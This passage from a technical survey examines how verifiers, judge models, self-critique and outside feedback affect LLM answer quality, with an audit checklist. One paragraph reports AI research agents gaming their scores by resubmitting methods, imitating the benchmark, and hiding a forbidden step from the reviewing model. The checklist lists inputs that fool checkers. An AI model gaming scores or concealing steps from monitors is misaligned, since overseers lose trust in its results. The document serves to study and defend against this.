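With a single attempt, the loop returns a correct program for 56% of tasks, a wrong one for 11%, and nothing for the rest. Unlimited attempts raise the share of correct programs to 72% and wrong ones to 28%, so the extra attempts add slightly more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy under these values is to stop after two attempts and report failure.

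Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each of several models. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger test suite to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models had more false positives among their accepted programs, and some couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models compared. At lower penalties, some models benefited from many more attempts because their false positives rose more slowly, a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. These results are for 2024 models on short tasks, so the numbers will have changed, but any checker with false positives still limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach.

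False negatives are less serious in this setting because the loop can sample another answer, but this helps only if another right answer has a fair chance of passing. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a rule that wrongly rejects one answer tends to reject other right answers to the same question. On such a question, the loop may run until a wrong answer passes.

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and a common method draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N works like raising the pass mark. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) discusses theoretical work by Dorner and colleagues on the trade-off between accuracy and computation. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, this work shows that the accuracy the method can reach depends on how the checker behaves at the strictest pass marks, which trials with few samples can't reveal. For example,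 a few wrong answers with top scores could go unnoticed at N = 4 but be chosen most of the time at N = 1,000.

### Testing the checker on the current model

A checker's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves and make obvious mistakes, whereas strong models more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the wrong solution looks correct. Gupta and Joshi cite these figures as evidence that checkers get worse as a model improves. The figures compare two different models, not stages in the training of one, but the same explanation would apply to a single model as it improves.

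The practical difference is large. Suppose both models are right half the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers. Filtering then raises the share of right answers to 74% for the weaker model but only 52% for the stronger one, a gain that hardly justifies running the judge. A real comparison on fairly easy maths problems showed a similar effect. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points ahead of Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points ahead after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. When the answering models were strong, GPT-4o was barely better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither caught many errors.

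An audit on an older model, or on a public set of sample answers, can therefore greatly underestimate the errors in feedback. Auditing is even harder during training, because the model changes every few minutes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran real tests alongside a judge model that predicted the test results, so they could measure the judge's accuracy on the model's own programs throughout training.

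### Several judges with the same blind spots

Requiring several judges to agree would greatly reduce the number of wrong answers accepted if the judges' errors were independent. Suppose three judges each have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and an answer is accepted only if all three accept it. The combined FPR would be 0.2³, or 0.008, and the combined TPR 0.9³, or 0.73. For the model that is right 10% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 33% to 91%. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, the share stays at 33% despite three times as many judgments.

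Real judges' errors are partly correlated. If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges by a standard formula. A correlation of 0.44 would reduce nine judges to two, about the number found in the study of nine leading judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.2. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine judges' votes recovered at most 11% of what was lost through correlation, although another study had more success with a method that models the shared causes of error.

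It makes more sense to add a checker that works differently from the existing one. A test suite and a judge that reads the code will probably miss different bugs, whereas two judges trained on similar text may well miss the same ones. If only judge models are available, they should at least come from different developers. In parallel work cited by Zhou and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that checking works particularly well when the judge and the answering model come from different model families.

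### Tasks with and without a clear measure

Everything so far assumes that someone can eventually establish which answers were right. Two studies from August 2026, both involving the AI company Anthropic, looked at research tasks that meet this assumption and others that don't.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten *alignment failures* that existing benchmarks could measure. An alignment failure is model behavior that goes against the wishes of its developers or users, such as deceiving people or agreeing with their false beliefs. For each failure, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

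The scoring was unusually careful. It combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any of them fails to improve, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one. A separate check disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the benchmark used for the final test.

The top-scoring methods improved on the original model in this hidden test for all ten failures. On the benchmarks that the agents could optimise, the best methods closed from 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For deception they closed over 80%, compared with 20% for methods from human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison is as much evidence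 of the value of frequent, reliable scores as of who had better ideas.

Even here, 2.4% of the 1,601 runs involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method, which can raise the best score through noise alone. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the model reviewing their code. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they caught cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, also reports cheating that was hard to predict, along with scores that did not capture what the research question was about.

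*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies the task of judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No test can settle this, so experienced researchers supplied the reference answers. At first they agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score left 92 comparisons, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

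The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice between two proposals 60% of the time overall, and 69% of the time when the proposals addressed different questions. Nearly all the other models' overall scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each overall score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so these results can't rank the models, but there is little sign that general progress has carried over to this task. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used very little computation and no web search. More effort might improve both the researchers' choices and the model's.

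For someone choosing a checker, the 77% matters as much as the 60%. If careful people disagree on almost a quarter of cases, an audit can't separate a judge's errors from errors in the labels. Collecting more opinions may not solve this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce badly misleading conclusions even if no AI system sabotages it. The forum version attributes this to correlation among studies that share assumptions, AI agents that share training data, and human reviewers who share biases, which can make consistent results look like stronger evidence than they are. It doesn't measure this effect, but the problem is the same as with the nine judges, on a larger scale.

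### Auditing a checker before use

1. Define a right answer, including whether the reasoning counts. Record the checker's version, settings and prompt, and give it the material that the answer has to respect.
2. Collect answers from the model that the checker will actually judge, on realistic tasks. If the loop revises answers, include revised ones, since their errors may be subtler.
3. Label a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers by a more reliable method, such as a much larger test suite or careful human review. Where the labels depend on judgement, have two people work independently and report how often they agree.
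4. Scale the counts back up before calculating TPR and FPR. If the checker accepted 270 of 1,000 answers and rejected 730, and the sample has 100 of each, every accepted answer in the sample stands for 2.7 answers and every rejected one for 7.3.
5. Label enough wrong answers. Finding no false positives among 30 wrong answers is still compatible with an FPR of about 10%. It takes roughly 300 to bring that limit down to 1%.
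6. Calculate the rates separately for easy and hard tasks, and put them into the formula with the model's accuracy on each. This shows how many accepted answers will be wrong and whether further attempts are worthwhile.
7. Try to break the checker. Rewrite right answers in other formats to look for false rejections. To look for false positives, submit an empty answer, a single colon, a confident opening with no solution, and a program that returns stored test results. A few successes here may matter more in training than a high rate of random errors.
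8. If several checkers vote, count how often they accept the same wrong answer, and compare that with the rate expected from independent errors.
9. Repeat the audit whenever the answering model changes. For training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and at the end.

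## Letting the model criticise its own answer

Asking a model to criticise its own answer is the easiest check to set up, because it needs no test suite, answer key or second model. Self-critique can also address qualities that no program can score, such as whether a letter sounds cold. But the same parameters produce both the answer and the critique, so whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it.

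### Self-Refine

Self-Refine, the best-known method of this kind, uses one model and three prompts. The first has the model write an answer, the second has it write specific comments that it could act on, and the third has it revise the answer using those comments. The software repeats the last two steps, keeping earlier versions in the prompt, until the model comments that nothing is left to fix or the process reaches its limit. The method involves no training, although the prompts contain worked examples of useful comments. In one illustration, the model had written a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. It commented that a loop is slow and a formula would do, then revised the code to use n(n + 1)/2.

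The original experiments covered seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making code more readable | Preference | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing sentences that use given words | Words covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
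| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School maths problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference scores show how often a judge chose each version in a direct comparison. The judge chose revised dialogue replies about three times as often as the originals. Gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, but maths results hardly changed. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its maths answers was that everything looked good, which left nothing to revise.

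Part of the gain on the word task came from a weak first prompt. The task is to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear, whereas the critique step looked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, Self-Refine raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%, using six extra calls to the model. They then added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the words. This raised coverage on the first attempt to 81.8% with no extra calls, and running Self-Refine on those answers lowered it to 75.1%.

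### GPT-4 on maths and planning

In the maths experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model answered in one call, reviewed its answer for problems in a second, and answered again in a third with the review in the prompt. GPT-4's score on 200 school maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after one review and to 178 after a second. When the software checked the answer key and had the model revise only its wrong answers, the score rose to 195.

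The run with the answer key helps narrow Reitich's range of 8 to 17 spoiled answers for the first review. That run corrected four of the nine wrong answers. If the unaided review also corrected four, it spoiled twelve, or about 6% of the right answers.

GPT-3.5 did far worse on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where reviewing its answers once cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test tend to look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option. Gentler wording did less harm. When the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on the maths problems fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. But none of the three prompts Huang and colleagues compared raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on either test.

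Self-critique should do better on problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Graph colouring is a standard example. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but checking one only means looking at each link in turn. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 benefits from this difference.

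They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, the Game of 24 and planning. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The planning problems came from Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same kind of problem with unfamiliar names. A short program or standard tool can check solutions to all of these problems without error. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds per problem, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt.

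The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100. In the last two columns, the model received no feedback. The software kept sending the original prompt until the error-free checker accepted an answer.

| | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names first error | Checker names all errors | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
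| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Performance on graph colouring collapsed because GPT-4 rejected correct colourings. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. The loop therefore discarded nearly every correct answer, prompted for another, and ran out of rounds with a wrong one. GPT-4 also rejected 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. Its overall accuracy as a checker hides these errors, because most of the proposed solutions were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. It judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. It accepted a slightly smaller share of correct colourings (4%) than of wrong ones (7%).

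GPT-4 checked Blocksworld plans reasonably well, rejecting 15% of right plans and accepting 19% of wrong ones, and self-critique raised its score from 40 to 55. Its error rates in the Game of 24 were similar (21% and 10%), yet its score dropped from 5 to 3. The two-puzzle drop could be chance, but it is odd that the score didn't rise. One reason may be that the self-critique loop used harder puzzles than most of those in the checking test. Another may be the written critiques, which often suggested wrong solutions. In graph colouring, the critiques mentioned links that didn't exist.

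Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback matters little and that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. That fits three of the four rows, where telling the model only whether its answer was correct worked about as well as listing its errors, and fresh attempts without feedback came close or did better. It doesn't fit Blocksworld, where the model solved 87 problems when told its first error, compared with 60 when told only whether its answer was correct and 72 with 25 fresh attempts.

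These results are from 2023 versions of GPT-4, so we can't use them to predict how a current model would do on the same puzzles. But they show why a self-critique loop needs the same audit as any other checker, with separate measurements of how often it rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

### Why a model misses its own errors

The simplest explanation for why a model misses its own errors is that it lacks the knowledge to catch them. A model that has learned a false date will write it and then approve it, and asking the model to be more careful won't supply the correct date. The same applies when a model misunderstands a problem, because a model judging an answer tends to solve the problem itself and compare the results.

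Models may also be biased towards their own text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) measured this by having ten frontier models rate the same piece of work in different positions in a conversation. Ratings were often more favourable when the work appeared as the model's own, in the same reply or an earlier one, than when the prompt presented it without an author. The bias also affected judgements of whether code was correct. It was strongest when the model had actually just produced the work, and much weaker or absent when a person or another model had produced it. An audit that gives the judge stored answers from other sources will therefore tend to miss the bias.

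The bias doesn't affect every kind of revision. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model accepts a fix to its own draft less readily than a fresh model does. Each draft broke an instruction that a program could check, and the program had confirmed the fix. Across four models, the difference was small or nonexistent. Earlier work found the clearest bias where models score or compare free-form writing, and Xu and colleagues (2024) found that it grew during self-refinement in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. Perhaps a model favours its own work when it has to find the fault itself but not when it is offered a fix that is plainly right, but the two 2026 experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

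A third explanation is that the model could correct the error but doesn't start to. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates this from missing knowledge by placing the same errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply. When the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, the model replies that this is wrong and gives 2. When the software instead writes "The answer is 3" at the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue, the model ends its turn without correcting the error.

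Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 20% has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. The errors ranged from off-by-one slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in competition maths. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%), had smaller blind spots.

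Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training data, which consists mostly of polished answers from people and models. In five common collections of training examples, the typical answer contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on the first kind of data has seen many corrections of other people's mistakes but almost none in the middle of its own replies.

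Tsui also found evidence of this in the internal activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging the difference between activations in the two conditions over many examples gives a direction that represents whose turn the text belongs to. Shifting the activations along this direction, towards the state for a user's message, made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. "Wait" hardly moves the activations in this direction, so it must work some other way. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory in which the blind spot arises when errors grow as the model generates text. However, their formula for how strong a prompt such as "Wait" must be gives no usable threshold in the cases where they say the blind spot occurs, so Tsui's account is the better guide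 for now.

The 64.5% figure describes errors that an experimenter planted, many of which the model would never have made. When errors that models had made and left uncorrected were presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may be errors that the models couldn't recognise wherever they appeared. Every test item also contains an error, so the tests show how many more errors models correct after "Wait", but not how many right answers they would abandon. The experiments with GPT-4 show that such losses matter.

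### Evidence that self-critique can help

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods on CorrectBench, a benchmark that samples about 100 questions from each of seven existing tests. The table shows accuracy, averaged over several models, for two baselines and the methods that use no outside information.

| | CommonsenseQA | GPQA (graduate science) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
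|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 80.0 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| Single answer, step by step | 78.0 | 16.5 | 92.0 | 72.6 |
| Plain critique (RCI) | 76.3 | 20.0 | 87.0 | 74.9 |
| Reflexion without tools | 63.9 | 19.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 78.5 | 37.4 | 92.2 | 79.3 |
| Self-Refine | 81.1 | 40.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

Plain critique, which Huang and colleagues had tested on maths, again made little difference or did slight harm. Reflexion did badly without the outside signals it was designed for. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification did better. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about the facts and calculations in its draft, answers them separately, and then revises. When it answers the questions without seeing the draft, it can't simply copy the draft's mistakes.

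The gain of around 20 points on GPQA needs caution because the single answers averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on its usual four-option questions. GPT-4o scored only 22.5%. Something other than scientific ignorance probably lowered the first score, such as answers in a form the scorer didn't recognise, and a second attempt of any kind might have fixed that. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt did as well as either successful method.

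Tie and colleagues also measured correction and corruption rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which allows a better estimate of the net effect. Combining them with the model's starting accuracy on each test gives the last column:

| Chain-of-Verification | Starting accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
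| AQuA (algebra problems) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

The method corrected a larger share of errors on HotpotQA than on GPQA, but the model had made so few errors on HotpotQA that the right answers changed to wrong ones cancelled out the benefit. Ranking the three tests by correction rate alone would put them in the wrong order of overall benefit.

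It may also be better to ask the model for its first faulty step than for a critique of the whole solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a method called Thought-ICS, in which the model writes its solution one step at a time, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each step. If the finished solution fails a check, the model names the first step that doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

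The experiments tested eight open models, from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of maths, science and common-sense questions. With an answer key to identify which solutions needed work, Thought-ICS produced gains of 15–31%. Using an answer key always inflates the gains from correction, so the more useful comparison is with the same procedure applied to ordinary, unstructured reasoning. With the same key and the same first answers, Thought-ICS corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions.

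The reason seems to be that numbered steps make the first error easier to find. When models tried to locate it, the steps they kept were all sound in 36–90% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 17–67% for unstructured reasoning. Retries that kept only sound steps were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as retries that kept the original mistake. Three Claude models provided the reference labels for where each error was, and all three agreed in 68% of cases, so the comparison between the two formats is more reliable than the exact percentages.

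Without the answer key, the models had to decide for themselves which solutions were wrong, and the benefit shrank. They flagged about three quarters of the wrong solutions they checked, but the loop corrected only 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. At those rates, the loop raises overall accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 73%. A version that included the model's comments in the retry nearly doubled the gain for the two GPT-OSS models, which were the most reliable at checking themselves, but smaller models struggled to use the comments. For models of 14 billion parameters or more, this version matched or beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification.

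### Checking inside the reasoning

Reasoning models do much of their checking before the user sees anything. Their long reasoning often includes a "wait", a second calculation or a change of approach, habits they pick up in training. When Tsui planted errors in their replies, they had little or no blind spot. With an error already in its reply, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90%, close to the 91% for the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off, scored 5% with it off, 79% with it off and "Wait" added, and 89% with it on.

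*First Try Matters* (2025) seems to point the other way. It examined how eight reasoning models worked through maths problems, and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. The final answers were hardly more accurate than the first candidates, so the models used many words to confirm what they already had. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, when a sensible allocation of effort would be the reverse.

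The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the reasoning. A model that fixes a slip in the third line of a calculation before reaching any answer has corrected itself, but *First Try Matters* counts this as part of the first candidate answer. Tsui's planted errors test this ability to recover before reaching an answer. By the time a reasoning model reaches an answer, it has had many chances to catch its mistakes, and those that remain are likely to be ones it can't detect.

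This would also explain why a separate round of self-critique helps a reasoning model so little. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training used reasoning from R1. Liu and Meng found mixed results for models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. These are among the newest measurements of self-critique on frontier models, but models have advanced since. A newer model might criticise its own work better, but it will also leave fewer errors to find, so self-critique could help it either more or less.

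### When self-critique is worth its cost

For questions with one short answer, a majority vote over several answers is usually more accurate than self-critique using the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's solutions. On the full GSM8K test, a single answer scored 76.7%. With nine responses per question, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. The debate's second round did not improve its score, while the vote kept improving as more answers were added.

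But voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. In the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, where right answers were rare and could take many forms, a vote over 15 attempts scored within two points of a single attempt on every problem set. Voting also doesn't work for an essay or a long program, because no two versions will match. In such cases, there are few alternatives to self-critique unless some outside check exists.

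Self-criticism is best suited to tasks whose requirements the model can check by reading the answer, such as a word limit, a required section, a polite tone, or the absence of harmful advice. Models can often judge these even when they can't judge a proof. The requirements should also go into the first prompt, since the constrained writing experiment shows how much that alone can achieve. The critique is then needed only for requirements the model overlooked, which may still be many in a long document with thirty of them.

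For reasoning problems, self-critique is worth considering only if the model starts below the break-even accuracy, and the number of extra tokens matters too. On MATH, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0%, but used 2,019 tokens per question against 791 for a single answer. The gain may justify the extra tokens, but Tie and colleagues didn't compare the method with a vote over two or three answers, which would have used about as many tokens.

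Several changes to the loop are easy enough to try before abandoning it. The prompt can ask whether the answer is correct instead of asking what is wrong with it. It can also ask for the first faulty step and keep the work before it. The software can present the answer as someone else's in a fresh conversation, which should reduce both the blind spot and the model's bias towards its own work. But a model that finds fault more readily may also reject more correct answers, so this version needs its own count of the correct answers it spoils.

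## Giving outside feedback and deciding when to stop

Outside feedback can give a model information that it would never find by rereading its own answer. Developers have to decide how much of that information to pass on and when to stop asking for revisions, while allowing for feedback that is sometimes false.

### How much detail to give

Feedback has roughly four levels of detail. For the median function that failed on lists of even length, they might look like this:

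| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The program is wrong. |
| Place of the error | The last line is wrong. |
| Explanation | A list of even length has no single middle item, so the last line returns the wrong number. |
| Fix | If the length is even, return the average of the two middle items. |

More detailed feedback takes more work to produce and is more likely to contain mistakes. A test suite always shows whether the code passes and often helps locate the error, but a person or a language model usually has to provide an explanation or a fix.

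Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the extra detail helps. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software and maths, and had a model plant errors in them, such as swapping one name for another, reversing a condition, or deleting a necessary step. Another model then revised each damaged answer, either with no feedback or with a short complaint in the style of an impatient user. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that the revision repaired.

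| Revising model | No feedback | Told it is wrong | Told what the problem is | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

(For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, but its breakdown by type of error supports the figures in the table.)

The fix removed a similar share of the errors that remained without feedback, 62% for Qwen3-8B and 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained 32 points against 9 for Gemini 3 Flash, which had few errors left to repair. Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. Every answer contained an error, so the experiment can't show how often the same complaints would have made a correct answer wrong.

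*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models under nearly ideal conditions. The nine tasks included competition maths, trivia, graduate-level science and five-digit multiplication. After each wrong answer the model tried again, up to ten times, with its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. In one version, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. In another, it wrote comments on its own attempt after seeing the correct answer. In the most helpful version, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments, with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. The software masked the final answer in the comments so the model couldn't copy it.

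Detailed comments helped a lot on the hardest tasks. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's comments, 26.7 points more than with verdicts alone. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. On the science benchmark GPQA, the comments raised the score by 10.6 points to 96.5%.

Even so, every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback it received. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15–25 points below that accuracy on AIME and 3–8 points below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the remaining failures of two versions of Claude 3.7 on four tasks. Depending on the task and version, between 62.8% and 100% were labelled as failures to follow clear and accurate feedback.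 Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels.

With bare verdicts as feedback on GPQA, Llama 4 Maverick still missed about 14% of the questions, even though it had far more than four attempts at each and its rejected answers were in the prompt. Each question has only four options, so a trivial program that never repeated a rejected option would answer every question within four attempts. On similar multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues saw models repeatedly choose the same one or two options.

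None of the suspected causes explained why models resisted feedback. Models were no more resistant when they had been confident in their first answer, when the question concerned a well-known subject, or when the solution needed more steps. Particular questions were not the cause either, since different models got stuck on different ones. Making the model's answers more random in each round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the checker had already rejected worked better, but scores still fell short of the attainable level.

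Some of this resistance may be justified. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. It answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work. The answer key named another crop, so the feedback was to look for an earlier cereal, with no evidence that one existed. The model repeated its answer, which is defensible.

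Correct feedback can still be hard to use. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, a 2026 case study on code that draws diagrams, found that some correct comments were too imprecise or incomplete to lead to the right change, and that some models ignored usable comments or applied only part of them.

Models vary widely in how much they gain from similar feedback. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) had models write formal proofs about whether two programs behave identically, then revise them using a proof checker's error messages. Over 1,000 evaluations, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. Opus improved from 54.5% to 97.5%, while GLM improved from 53.0% to 79.5%. The scores without feedback come from a single attempt, so extra attempts account for some of the gain.

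### When detail beats another attempt

These results seem to conflict with the puzzle experiments by Stechly and colleagues, in which a bare verdict worked about as well as a list of errors on three of four problem sets. A third experiment helps explain the difference. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) had language models write short lists of rules for steering a robot around a map. The robot sometimes slips sideways and has to avoid a moving obstacle. A *model checker*, a program that calculates the exact probability of success or failure, tested each list. Its feedback showed the situations that most often led to failure, the rule that applied in each, and the risk of each possible move.

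Rules written with this feedback met the requirements on 91.3% of new random maps, compared with 77.0% for rules written by starting again from the original prompt each time, with the same limit on attempts.

| | Puzzles and planning | Competition maths | Robot rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Tries | Up to 15 | Up to 10 rounds | 8 runs of up to 7 rounds |
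| Detailed feedback | First error | Hints based on the answer and worked solution | The rule that failed, where, and the risk of each move |
| Compared with | Bare verdict | Bare verdict | Fresh attempts |
| Gain from detail | −2 to +2 points, but +27 on Blocksworld | +26.7 points | +14.3 points |

The number of attempts matters because a loop with a reliable checker needs only one success. If each fresh attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

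1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 15 attempts 96% of the time, so detailed feedback can help only a little. If the chance is 1%, 15 attempts will succeed only 14% of the time, and information about the solution helps far more. The robot experiment looks like the second case. A single attempt scored 76.2% on random maps, and dozens of fresh attempts added almost nothing, presumably because they kept failing in the same ways.

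The content of the feedback matters too. In graph colouring, learning that two linked points share a colour rules out only one of a great many bad combinations. Comments based on a worked AIME solution can point towards the right method. Blocksworld may have been the exception among the puzzles because naming the first impossible move also shows that the model can keep the earlier moves. These explanations fit the results, but none of the experiments here varied the task, the model and the number of attempts separately.

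Fresh attempts with a bare verdict are therefore the natural baseline for a system that produces detailed feedback.

### Real complaints and judges that miss the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their comparison with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A model first removed complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as asking for a vegan version of a pasta recipe after the fact. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it could see them and 70% when it revised the answer without them. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with the complaints and 26% without them. A judge model decided whether each complaint was resolved. It agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24), so the figures for real complaints are much less certain than those for planted errors.

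Earlier work found that user feedback hardly improved answers, possibly because of how researchers compared the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro two revisions of the same answer, one written with feedback and one without, and asked which was better. They then looked at the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the fixed answer in just 54.6% of these cases when the errors were planted. When the complaints were real, it chose the fixed answer in 34.0% and the unfixed one in 62.8%.

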